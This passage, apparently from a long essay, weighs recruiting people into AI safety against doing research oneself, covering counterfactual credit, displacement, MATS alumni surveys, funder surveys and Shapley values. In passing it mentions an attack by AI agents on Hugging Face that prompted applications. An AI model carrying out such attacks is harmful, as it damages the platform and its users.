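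This illustration assumes that applicants have the same spread of ability as working researchers, which may be generous to the applicants. Its correlation comes from mentors' ratings, and the correlation with useful research could easily be lower. But it shows that noisy selection is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a fellowship that cannot tell its best applicants from its good ones can still raise q a great deal by turning most people away.

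A recruiter cannot take credit for all of that increase, because the recruiter adds people to the applicant pool and the fellowship chooses among them. MATS's applicants grew from 878 to 2,210 over four numbered cohorts, and MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* finds that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts with data, although the selection process changed. The analysis suggests that the applicant pool limits quality more than the scoring rules do. If so, persuading a few outstanding people to apply may help more than improving the application form again. But ratings would also stay stable if mentors graded each cohort against its own average, so they are weak evidence that quality held up.

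### First recruits and later ones

An individual usually starts by recruiting friends, while a programme can also recruit strangers. Ryan Carey had the most success with his closest friends from high school and a local discussion group. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, he explains that best friends are much easier to recruit than other friends, that friends of friends are harder still, and that recruiting anyone gets harder after university.

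Carey's explanation is mostly about k, since later recruits take more work. But q probably falls too, because talented people tend to have talented friends. Suppose the logarithms of two close friends' output have a correlation of 0.5. If our researcher is at the 95th percentile, a close friend would produce, on average, 64% as much as the researcher and twice as much as a random recruit. The friend is likely to be the weaker of the two, so "equally talented" is optimistic even for a close friend.

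This sets a limit on how long to spend recruiting someone. With the cautious inputs for everything except q, winning over such a friend is worth about five months of the researcher's own work, and winning over a random recruit about two and a half. If the friend takes a month of evenings and weekends, the researcher should go ahead. Once each new recruit takes three months of full-time effort, the researcher should go back to research, even if the first few conversations went well.

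Similarly, Carey has sometimes told university students not to spend too much time on recruiting, especially top students who could become distinguished academics or policymakers. He guesses, very roughly, that the best amount may be one full-time month for some people and a full-time year for others.

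## Whether the recruit would have entered the field anyway

The variable c is the share of a recruit's entry into the field that the recruiter caused. The two values used for it so far, 0.3 in the cautious case and 0.1 for BlueDot's alumni, were guesses.

### Creating a researcher or speeding one up

A recruiter *creates* a researcher if the person would otherwise never have worked on AI safety. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people into jobs at animal charities, based its measure of success on this idea. One unit is roughly the good done by causing a top candidate to "materialize out of nowhere" and take an average job at an effective charity. By Animal Advocacy Careers' own count (2022), more than 50 people had found a job, internship or volunteer role within six months of signing up for its course. It did not treat that as 50 units, because some of them would have found a role anyway.

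Few recruits would never have entered the field without the recruiter. More often the recruiter causes a *speed-up*, meaning that the person enters the field earlier than they would have otherwise. Suppose someone has 20 working years left and spends them all on AI safety, but without the recruiter would have spent the first two on something else. The recruiter has added two years of research. If the person would never have entered the field otherwise, the recruiter would have added 20, so the recruiter gets a tenth of the credit for the speed-up, and c = 0.1.

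Recruiting someone earlier than they would have entered the field adds years of research only if they stop at a fixed date, such as retirement. If they would spend ten years in the field whenever they started, an earlier start makes the same research happen sooner but doesn't add any.

Even if the recruit would have entered the field anyway, having them start sooner can be much better. The table shows the credit for starting the 20-year career earlier, first with no discounting and then at the cautious case's discount rate of 0.2 a year.

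| Speed-up | Share of the credit, no discounting | Share of the credit at 0.2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.5% | 10% |
| One year | 5% | 18% |
| Two years | 10% | 34% |
| Four years | 20% | 56% |

Discounting reduces the 20-year career to the equivalent of 4.9 years, but it barely reduces the value of the first two years, which are the ones the recruiter added. So somebody who thinks research matters most in the next few years should not be very concerned that the recruit would have entered the field in two years anyway, because they already give little weight to most of the years the recruit would have worked regardless.

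80,000 Hours seems to have thought of its impact mainly as speeding up career changes. In a comment on Joey's *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018), a member of its staff wrote that the organisation rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change. It usually assumed that the person would have made the same change anyway, six months to four years later. Those are the first and last rows of the table, and without discounting, every row falls below 30%. The comment is eight years old, covers careers of every kind and describes an assumption, not a measurement. But 80,000 Hours had an incentive to claim more, so a recruiter who assumes a c of 0.8 should be able to explain why they are doing so much better.

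In practice a recruiter does not know which kind of recruit they have, and c is an average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the recruit would never have come, a 50% chance that they would have come two years later, and a 30% chance that they would have come at the same time. With no discounting,

c = 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.25.

Four fifths of this comes from the one-in-five chance that the recruit would never otherwise have entered the field. The most useful question to ask a recruit is therefore how likely that was, and the next is when they would have entered anyway. Another commenter on Joey's post had tried asking organisations how much credit they deserved for policy changes. They gave answers like 40%, which the commenter could not interpret. Asking when the change would have happened without them worked better.

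### Taking a job that somebody else would have done

A recruit who would not have entered the field otherwise can still add little if they take a job that another candidate would have done equally well. This is called *displacement*. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have entered it otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the role.

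The formula has no term for displacement, but one is easy to add. Suppose that, without the recruit, there was a 60% chance that the post would have gone to another candidate who is 80% as good. The recruit adds all of their own work if the post would have stayed empty and a fifth of it if not, so the expected share is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. For the organiser with eight entrants a year, this correction lowers M on the cautious inputs from 2.6 to 1.3.

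A candidate who loses a job to the recruit may get another AI safety job and displace somebody else, who may do the same. The field gains a researcher if this chain ends at a post that would have stayed empty. If it ends with somebody giving up on AI safety, the field has only exchanged that person for the recruit.

Hardly anybody has evidence on whether recruits would have entered the field anyway, because getting it means questioning employers instead of recruits. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found was a remark by 80,000 Hours that, in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

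### What people say brought them in

There is much more evidence on whether the recruit would have entered the field anyway, nearly all of it from asking recruits. Coefficient Giving has run two large surveys, the first in 2020, when it was called Open Philanthropy.

For that survey, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people its advisers expected to do a great deal of good in their careers, in AI safety and other fields such as biosecurity. It offered each person $200, and 217 replied, a high response rate for a questionnaire that took around three hours. Some of the advisers worked at organisations the survey asked about.

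Respondents to an Open Philanthropy survey named up to four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do. Open Philanthropy received 867 answers, including personal influences like "my mom", and could tie 45–50% of the answers to effective altruism and related communities.

The results depended on how the funder asked. When respondents wrote freely, Open Philanthropy itself ranked 13th or 15th among the influences, depending on the measure, but it ranked first or second when they worked from a list of 34 organisations, writings and forums. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth named one influence unprompted but chose a different one instead when they saw the list.

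In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal reports that 60% of the 329 respondents to the 2023 survey listed, without prompting, at least one programme or organisation then funded by her team among their top four influences. University groups were the most common, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing was at 11%, and MATS, then very new, was at 2%.

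Bergal acknowledges several weaknesses in the survey. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, which would tend to over-represent people helped by field-building. Respondents knew who was asking and may have had the funder's grantees in mind. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. Her team tries to correct for some of these problems in its own work, but the 60% figure is uncorrected.

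Even a perfect sample would leave a larger problem, because "this influenced me" does not mean "I would not have entered the field without it". Somebody who names a university group, a book, a conference and a friend may have needed all four, or any one of them might have been enough. In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy told respondents not to worry about what would have happened otherwise while they listed their influences. It said it would ask about that later, but none of the four measures of impact in its published results uses the answers.

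The surveys also leave out people who did not enter the field. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, which opens the report on the 2020 survey, describes the data as mostly about success stories. Data on people who met the same student group but went into banking would show how often such groups fail to change anything, and data on people who became safety researchers without meeting one would show how often the groups are unnecessary.

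So we can't derive a value of c from the 60%. Out of 100 researchers, 60 would name a funded programme. If one in three of those 60 would never have entered the field without it, the programmes created 20 careers, but if the share was one in twenty, they created only three. The surveys do support Bergal's more modest claim that deliberate efforts often affect what people do with their careers. It would be odd for so many people to name such programmes unprompted if the programmes had made no difference.

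### Four testimonials

Bergal also asked people whose work she considers important how they came to do it. She says her selection is partly cherry-picked, but their answers show more clearly than the surveys who would not have entered the field otherwise and who would just have entered later.

Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance by default and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours and a year of AI safety internships helped change his plans. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research thinks Harvard's AI safety group was "probably fairly counterfactual" for him, and imagines that without it he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. Without these influences, either could easily have stayed out of the field.

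For two members of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, support seems mainly to have sped up their entry into the field. Catherine Brewer says that being around people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety brought things forward by "like six months or something", though it also led to a fellowship. Julian Hazell credits a grant and another fellowship with a much faster start, but says he would "probably" have found a way into the field regardless.

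Six months is 2.5% of a 20-year career. Hazell's "probably" is harder to put a number on, and matters more. If it means 80%, there is a 20% chance that the whole career would never have happened. With no discounting, removing that chance is worth four years of work, twice as much as a certain speed-up of two years.

### What MATS alumni did next

Training programmes can also count how many of their alumni end up in the field. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the respondents, 78% were doing alignment research, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were.

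MATS also asked respondents what difference the programme had made, and 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. That figure combines the two answers, so it doesn't show how many chose each. Another 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These answers are about particular papers, and someone who would not have written one paper without MATS might have written another.

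The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this perhaps the most significant finding, because people that motivated are most likely to have entered the field on their own. MATS may then be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as its effect on them. This worry is fair, but alumni may also have been willing to work unpaid because MATS offered mentors they could not have reached otherwise.

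MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The published breakdown is hard to trust. It shows at least 83% of every cohort working at an AI safety organisation, while the accompanying summary gives 50–80% or more. It also shows at least half of every cohort at a frontier AI company, which is difficult to reconcile with a question about current employer. MATS advises treating the survey as an upper bound, since engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to reply.

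The alumni's explanations of how MATS helped are more useful. Among them, 32 credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to the field whoever gets the job, but a stronger résumé or a reference works partly by moving one candidate ahead of another. This is displacement unless it helps the employer choose better or fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

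The most recent figure comes from MATS's call for applications to its summer 2026 programme. MATS had trained 446 fellows by then, and it says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded an organisation or company in the field.

A placement rate of 80% is compatible with MATS accounting for almost any share of the fellows now in the field, because some might have entered it anyway. If 20% of all fellows would have been in the field without MATS, the programme accounts for three quarters of those there now. If 60% would have been, it accounts for one quarter, and if 75% would have been, it accounts for one sixteenth.

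Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, wrote in reply to Thomas-Walters that the program's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He does not claim that most fellows would otherwise have stayed out of the field. If he is right, c should mostly reflect people entering the field sooner, along with some who would not have entered it otherwise.

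But c can also leave out some of a programme's effect. Marius Hobbhahn received a book about AI risk in his first week of university in 2015, took degrees to prepare for AI safety work, and had a grant to do it before he joined MATS in 2023. MATS had very little to do with his entering the field. Yet he says that Apollo Research, the organisation he then founded to test AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS.

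### The comparison nobody has published

The obvious way to find out how many fellows would have entered the field anyway is to look at applicants who did not get in. Thomas-Walters searched for such a comparison at 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published one or used any other control group. Every programme that discussed the question had only asked its participants.

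Most of these programmes score their applicants, and those just below the cutoff are probably very similar to those just above it. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes comparing how many in each group work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision. Much of this information is public, on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study would not depend on who answers a survey. MATS has already linked its fellows' applications to their later publications, which gives it half of the data it needs.

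Suppose that 80% of the fellows and 55% of the near misses were in the field after 18 months. The programme would have raised the share by 25 points, and c for the fellows in the field would be about 0.3. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way, small enough to rule out zero effect. With only 15 people close to the line on each side, it would be about 32 points, which is too large to rule that out. This is why Thomas-Walters would prefer to pool several programmes.

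Such a study could still mislead in at least four ways.

- Rejection may discourage people who would have carried on if the programme had never existed, as the organisers of Yale's fellowship suspected of their own applicants (*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*). The programme would then look better than it is.
- A fellow may take a job that would have gone to the near miss. The study would record one success and one failure, a large effect, although the field has the same number of people as before.
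- Near misses may enter through some other fellowship, which would make training programmes as a whole look less useful than they are.
- The result would apply to people near the line, while most of a programme's value may come from its best few fellows, who have no counterpart among the rejected.

Some evidence exists on whether rejected people give up. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants as candidates for a place, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. So several hundred people kept trying, and they were stronger on average than the newcomers. We don't know how many others quit after a rejection, and that number matters just as much.

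A randomised trial would avoid some of these problems. Animal Advocacy Careers, an organisation in a neighbouring field, has run two, testing an online course and hour-long advice calls modelled on those of 80,000 Hours. It interprets the results as tentative evidence that both had positive effects. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who gives career advice, but it is little help in estimating how many AI safety careers a fellowship creates.

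Kidd opposes randomising places at MATS. He argues that very capable AI may be only a few years away, that worse fellows would waste volunteer mentors' time, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to applicants MATS has already rejected. Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, so the funder may know more about c than outsiders can.

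### Safety research by people nobody recruited

If many people now take up AI safety without help from field-builders, a recruit is more likely to have entered the field anyway. Conference papers suggest that many do. From 2019 to mid-2026, the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 55,794 papers. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety research from their titles and abstracts, and safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

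In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available did, or 16%. The dedicated organisations are publishing more every year, but most of the growth has happened outside them.

The count doesn't show that 84% of safety researchers needed no recruiter, because it covers papers rather than people and detects a link only through first-page affiliations and acknowledgements. A doctoral student who joined a university safety group, did a BlueDot course and then wrote a safety paper with an ordinary supervisor would count as an outsider. The list of organisations is also incomplete, so the 16% of papers with a detected link is a minimum.

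The definition of safety is broad too. The largest topics are interpretability (657 papers), training models to follow human intentions (457) and resistance to adversarial inputs (298). Academics had studied the last of these for years for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Only nine papers were about control, which means keeping AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm, so a recruiter who wants more work on control can't assume that universities will supply it. The count covers only conference papers, and safety organisations publish much of their work in reports and blog posts, so the outsiders' share of all safety research is probably lower than their share of papers.

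Even taken at face value, the growth weakens the multiplier argument less than it seems to. If safety's share of papers roughly matches the chance that a randomly chosen machine-learning researcher will work on safety, that chance has risen from about 1 in 300 in 2019 to about 1 in 12 now. Someone who recruits such a researcher today can still take credit for up to eleven twelfths of the researcher's safety career.

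Recruiters, however, mostly meet people who signed up for something, not random researchers. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course "because they're already interested in the topic". Recent news has made many more people interested. Kairos, which supports university groups and runs the research programme SPAR, received 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier (Kairos, 2026). Many applicants said that events such as the attack by AI agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had prompted them to apply. Kairos's own rapid growth may explain part of the rise, and many of the extra applications were weak.

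Kairos identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and it believes that a large fraction of these moves were mostly due to its efforts. One of its reasons is that many of these people had taken part in no other AI safety programme. But somebody who decides to work on AI safety after reading the news, and applies to the first programme they find, will also have only one programme on their record. If people now decide to enter the field because of the news, recruiters can still offer training and introductions, but these are more likely to help people enter the field sooner than to be the reason they enter it.

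### Whether the field has room for another researcher

If the field has more good candidates than jobs, an extra candidate mostly displaces someone else. If jobs stay empty because nobody suitable applies, an extra suitable candidate is a clear gain. In 2026, some recruits seem to displace other candidates, while others fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships this year, about twice the roughly 1,000 people 80,000 Hours counted in the whole field in 2025. Both figures are rough, and some people do two fellowships. But if 80% of 2,000 graduates wanted to stay, the field would need to find room for 1,600 people in a single year.

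A shortage of senior researchers is the main limit on hiring. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and found that organisations often could not take on juniors, even when they had the money, because they had too few experienced researchers to supervise them. They therefore hired people who needed almost no supervision, preferably ones a trusted colleague had already worked with. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but could not get approval to hire.

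AI may be making this worse for juniors. Interviewees reported that senior engineers get far more out of coding agents because they notice badly designed code, which juniors often accept uncritically. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and expected research taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, to become more valuable.

Fellowships are selective in the same way. Żurek finds that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but many still take fewer people than they have room for. An extra applicant who meets the bar at one of these programmes fills a place that would otherwise have stayed empty, while one who doesn't only adds to the reviewing work. Organisations hiring generalists, such as operations staff and programme managers, have a similar problem. Żurek has heard of openings that attract hundreds of applications,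 almost none of which meet the organisation's expectations.

Money looks less scarce than supervision, at least for field-building. Kairos has just received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, and in January it had a staff of three. A commenter on Bergal's post expects much more funding soon from donors who work at Anthropic, and argues that good people and projects to fund will then be in short supply. This favours recruiting if the recruits can do the work that lacks people.

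The number of posts isn't fixed either. In the 2024 survey, 29% of MATS alumni were working independently, without taking a post from anyone. Alumni also sometimes create jobs for others. Suppose one fellow in ten co-founds an organisation, and each founder's share of it is five jobs. Ten fellows would then create five jobs, and about eight of the ten want to stay in the field. The new jobs would make up much of the shortage of posts, but the new organisations wouldn't add supervision unless they also attracted experienced people.

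The choice of recruit therefore matters a lot. In an invented example with a 20-year career and no discounting, a computer science student is already applying to fellowships. Without the recruiter, the student would have a 20% chance of never entering the field and an 80% chance of entering a year later, so the recruiter is responsible for 24% of the student's career (c = 0.24). The job the student eventually gets would otherwise have had a 70% chance of going to somebody 90% as good, so only 37% of the value of the student's work is additional. The recruiter has added about 9% of a career.

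An experienced research manager at a technology company, who has never considered AI safety, has an 80% chance of never entering the field without the recruiter, and otherwise enters two years sooner, so c = 0.82. There was a 20% chance that somebody else would have taken the manager's post and been 70% as good, so 86% of the value of the manager's work is additional. The recruiter has therefore added about 70% of a career (0.82 × 0.86). Even if the two recruits were equally good at the work, it would be worth spending nearly eight times as long persuading the manager as the other recruit.

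## Who gets the credit for a recruit's research

The research manager in the last example entered the field because of a recruiter. Suppose that the manager also needed a course to learn the subject and a mentor for a first project, and would have given up if any of the three had been missing. The recruiter, the course organiser, the mentor and the manager can then each truthfully say that the field would have lost the manager's whole career without them, so adding up their claims counts one career four times.

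### Four organisations and one donation

The best-known version of this problem is about money. In Joey's example, a donor hears about effective altruism from the nonprofit Charity Science, reads the blogs of Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, signs both of their pledges, and gives $1,000 to the charity evaluator GiveWell. If each of the four organisations spent $500 on this donor, each reports raising $2 for every $1 it spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

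Joey thinks the same thing happens with people's work. The charity Fortify Health would not exist without its founders. They believed it would not exist without Charity Science's support either, and its early donors could also claim some of the credit. An evaluation of such a project could easily show four times the impact it really had.

Credit for careers in AI safety could also be counted more than once. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey named about four influences each. If all of those influences had been necessary and each had received credit for the whole career, the total would have been about four times as many careers as there were people.

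Joey compares this to an episode at the World Health Organization, where a staff member found that the estimated deaths from four diseases in one country exceeded the country's total deaths. The comparison is only partly right. If each death has one official cause, estimates that exceed the total must contain a mistake. But a recruit can need help from four people, and then all four claims to credit may be correct.

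### Why every claim can be true

John Halstead explained this in a comment on Joey's post. In his example, Darren is the only member of Giving What We Can and gives $1 million over his life because of it. Without the organisation, Darren would give nothing, so its impact is $1 million. Without Darren, the organisation would raise nothing, so his impact is also $1 million. If neither existed, the loss would still be only $1 million. Each figure compares the actual world with a different alternative, so the first two need not add up to the third.

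*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post defending the same view, gives a simpler example. If a debater wins by two judges to one, the debater and the two judges who voted for them were each necessary for the victory.

Dividing the credit can also lead people to choose badly. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines four people who can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save fifty lives alone. If that person takes a quarter of the credit for the joint rescue, it counts as twenty-five lives, so they leave to save the fifty, and fifty more people die than if they had stayed. In another of his cases, four rescuers will save the hundred anyway, and a fifth person must choose between joining them and saving ten others. An equal share of the credit is twenty lives, so the fifth person joins, which saves no one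 extra, and the ten die.

Recruiters can take too little credit for a recruit's research or too much. If a mentor's help would secure a ten-year research career, but the mentor counts only a quarter of it, the mentor will prefer a project worth three years of research, and the field will lose seven years. A recruiter who takes too much credit can end up as the fifth person persuading a student whom the other four would have persuaded anyway.

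### Plans that look good one at a time

Even if all four organisations in Joey's example are right about their impact, the movement is $1,000 worse off. Another commenter on Joey's post argued that this was the real problem, and that people who can plan together should compare joint plans.

In the commenter's example, Anna and Bob have $600 each. Anna can give hers to the Against Malaria Foundation or to The Life You Can Save, and Bob can give his to the foundation or to Giving What We Can. Casey will give the foundation $1,000, but only if The Life You Can Save introduces Casey to effective altruism and Giving What We Can makes the case for donating. The table shows how much the foundation receives.

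| | Bob funds Giving What We Can | Bob gives directly |
|---|---|---|
| Anna funds The Life You Can Save | $1,000 | $600 |
| Anna gives directly | $600 | $1,200 |

If Anna knows that Bob will fund Giving What We Can, her best choice is to fund The Life You Can Save, because $1,000 is more than $600. Bob can reason the same way about Anna. Each has made the best choice given what the other is doing, but together they have lost $200. Halstead agreed with this point.

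*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argues, in response to a similar example, that such problems disappear once people think carefully about what the others would do. Anna should give directly if Bob would then do the same, but she is right to fund the other half of Giving What We Can if he will fund his half whatever she does. This is good advice for Anna, but it doesn't help the pair if each expects the other to keep funding Giving What We Can and neither says anything.

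Parfit recognised this gap and held that someone who has done the best act available to them should still ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better. If they could have persuaded the group, they should have done so. *Counterfactual credit assignment* reaches a similar conclusion with an example in which two people save three chickens when they could have saved four. If one persuades the other to switch and then switches too, the persuader can count the extra chicken as their own impact. So Anna can keep reasoning about counterfactuals, as long as talking to Bob is one of her options.

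The order in which people act also matters. Suppose each of Joey's four organisations spends its $500 only when the donor reaches it, and would otherwise have used the money equally well elsewhere. An organisation that turns the donor away loses the donation, but it also saves the money it and the later organisations would have spent.

| Organisation | Money still to be spent | Donation | Net gain from going ahead |
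|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Second | $1,500 | $1,000 | −$500 |
| Third | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Fourth | $500 | $1,000 | $500 |

The fourth organisation should finish the job, because the other $1,500 has gone whatever it does. The first should never have started.

A recruiter usually acts before the recruit is taught or mentored, so they should count the time others will later spend on teaching and mentoring. The mentor can ignore the time the recruiter has already spent. Suppose a recruit's career is worth three years of the recruiter's research, and that recruiting and training them takes one year of the recruiter's time, half a year of a course organiser's and one year of a mentor's, all equally valuable. The recruiter's multiplier is 3/2.5, or 1.2. When the mentor decides whether to take the recruit on, the multiplier is 3, because only the mentor's year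 is still to be spent. If the course would have run anyway with an empty seat, the recruiter can leave out the organiser's half-year, which raises their multiplier to 1.5.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result so that the shares add up to the total. A party's share is the average amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

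If a research career requires both a recruiter and a recruit, whichever of them arrives second adds the whole career, because nothing happens until both are present. Each arrives second in one of the two possible orders, so averaging over the orders gives each half the credit.

Now suppose there are two recruiters, A and B, and either would have been enough. There are six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Who adds the career |
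|---|---|
| A, B, recruit | Recruit |
| B, A, recruit | Recruit |
| A, recruit, B | Recruit |
| B, recruit, A | Recruit |
| Recruit, A, B | A |
| Recruit, B, A | B |

The recruit gets 4/6, or two thirds, and each recruiter gets one sixth. More generally, with n interchangeable recruiters, the recruit gets n/(n + 1) and the recruiters share the rest. With ten recruiters, each gets less than 1% of the credit for the recruit's career.

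Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people trying to do good should maximise this number instead of their counterfactual impact. He gets the same shares for a job that one or two interchangeable applicants could fill, with the employer in the recruit's place. (His figures for seven applicants are actually the ones for six.)

He argues that counterfactual impact can understate a person's contribution as well as overstate it. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and either would have done it without the other, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero. Similarly, two recruiters each have a counterfactual impact of zero if the other would have stepped in, even though the field needs one of them to act. The Shapley value gives both recruiters some credit.

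The Shapley value also gives a sensible answer in Joey's example. If all four organisations were necessary, each gets credit for $250 of the donation after spending $500, so each can see that it is losing money. In Sempere's own example, twenty people can each do a project worth 10 alone or join a project worth 100 that needs all twenty. If they compare counterfactual impact, they all join, because each person's impact is 100 rather than 10, and together they produce 100. They would produce 200 by working separately, which is what they choose if they use Shapley values, because joining is then worth only 5 to each of them.

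### Whether a decision should turn on credit

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that using the Shapley value leads to bad decisions when other people have already made theirs. Sempere (2020) quotes this objection and tries to answer it in *Shapley Values II*. Suppose a project costs $2,000 and is worth 15, and somebody has already paid half. You can pay the other half or spend your $1,000 on something worth 10. Your half of the credit for the project would be 7.5, so a simple use of the Shapley value favours the alternative, and the world gets 10 instead of 15. Ord suggested treating people who have already committed as part of the background and sharing credit only among people still deciding.

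Sempere replies that this would let others manipulate you. If you always complete whatever someone else has half-funded, they can commit early to their favourite project and draw in your money. This is a danger for a large funder that deals with the same people every year, but it seems much less relevant to a mentor deciding whether to take on a student someone else has already recruited.

His better answer to Parfit is that the full calculation includes what each person could do alone, which an equal split of the credit leaves out. The rescuer who could save fifty people alone has a Shapley value of 62.5 lives for joining the rescue and 50 for leaving, so they should join, as Parfit thought.

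But Sempere also admits that the Shapley value has odd properties. If Peter tells Anna about a project, and she puts in all the money and a hundred hours of work, each gets half the credit. By the same logic, a recruiter whose one-hour conversation was necessary gets half the credit for a thirty-year career. A party can also increase its share by splitting up. If a course and a recruit are both necessary, the course gets half the credit, but if the course divides into two teams that are both necessary, the teams get two thirds between them.

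The shares also depend on who we count as a contributor. Suppose a student needed both a friend's encouragement and a book about AI risk to become a safety researcher. The friend's encouragement made the same difference however we divide the credit, but the friend gets half if we treat the book as background and a third if we also count its author.

Halstead rejects the idea of credit altogether, and his example in the comments on Joey's post shows why it can mislead a donor. In the example, a hundred organisations work for a policy change that any fifty of them could have won. An equal split gives each one a hundredth of the credit, but a donor who funded one of them made no difference to whether the policy changed.

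A commenter on *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* points out that sharing credit fairly and deciding what to do are separate problems. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share credit, but someone choosing between research and recruiting has to decide what to do.

### A career choice and a grant portfolio

Counterfactual impact is the better measure for one person's career choice, and c stands for it in the formula for M. If the recruit also needed a mentor, the recruiter should count the mentor's time against the benefit, as in the examples above, rather than halve c. Doing both would count the mentor's help against the recruiter twice.

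Recruiters should also count the time they save other people. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* points out that if Amy takes an opportunity that Bob would otherwise have taken, Bob is free to do something else. If Bob shares her aims, what he does instead is part of Amy's impact. So a recruiter who wins over somebody a colleague would have recruited anyway may still achieve something. If the colleague uses the time saved to find another recruit who is half as good, the first recruiter has in effect added half a recruit.

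A funder who pays for several programmes should compare their total cost with their total results. Suppose a student group, a course and a fellowship each spend $100,000 for every researcher they help produce, all three are necessary, and the funder values a researcher at $250,000. The table shows what happens if the funder closes some of them and the others keep spending.

| Programmes closed | Money saved | Value lost | Net |
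|---|---|---|---|
| One | $100,000 | $250,000 | −$150,000 |
| Two | $200,000 | $250,000 | −$50,000 |
| All three | $300,000 | $250,000 | +$50,000 |

A funder who reviews one grant at a time will renew all three every year, because closing any one of the organisations looks like a mistake. The funder will see that they lose money only by reviewing all three together. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends treating organisations as a single entity when what each one does depends on the others. If one has already done its work, or will do it regardless, a donor can ignore its costs.

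The funder still has to decide how to divide the money, and 80,000 Hours has found no fully satisfactory rule. Equal shares would reward organisations for splitting up, and shares proportional to costs would reward them for wasting money. Bargaining would favour whoever can most easily walk away, often whoever is already rich. 80,000 Hours had not evaluated the Shapley value, and for now it prefers to judge how significant each contribution was, perhaps by asking how hard that contribution would be for another group to replicate.

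Double counting is probably less severe in practice than in these examples, because few programmes are strictly necessary and some claim only part of the credit. 80,000 Hours, for example, usually claims no more than 30% of a career change. But Coefficient Giving funds both 80,000 Hours and Kairos, and the same student could easily get advice from one and a research placement from the other. Coefficient Giving should count that student only once when it adds up what its grants have achieved.

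## Whether recruits do the work the recruiter hoped for

Even if a recruiter deserves full credit for someone's career, they gain little from it if the recruit spends it on work the recruiter does not value. The cautious case uses g = 0.8, a guess that 80% of the work would be work the recruiter values. The true value of g could be much lower if the recruiter's views change and the recruit's do not. It could even be negative if recruits end up making AI more powerful instead of safer.

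### When the recruiter changes their mind

Ryan Carey thinks recruits mostly keep the views they arrived with. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, he writes that effective altruism told its members to help answer a question rather than adopt a fixed ideology, but their attitudes hardened anyway. When leaders later turned to what they saw as higher priorities, members complained that the new message did not represent them.

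A commenter called AGB replied that this is an argument for recruiting. In AGB's example, someone in 2015 can spend a year either working on cause P or recruiting, and chooses recruiting because they expect it to produce two years of equally good work by others. By 2020 the recruiter has moved to cause Q, which they consider ten times as valuable, and only 25% of the recruits have moved too. Those recruits contribute six months of work on Q, which is less time than the year the recruiter gave up but is worth five years on P. Recruiting therefore did five times as much good as the direct work would have done.

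AGB's figure is slightly too low, as AGB acknowledges, because it ignores the recruits who stayed with P. Let R be the years of work that a year of recruiting produces, f the share of recruits who follow, and b the value of the new cause relative to the old one. Measured in years of work on P, recruiting is worth

R × (1 + f × (b − 1)) = 2 × (1 + 0.25 × 9) = 6.5.

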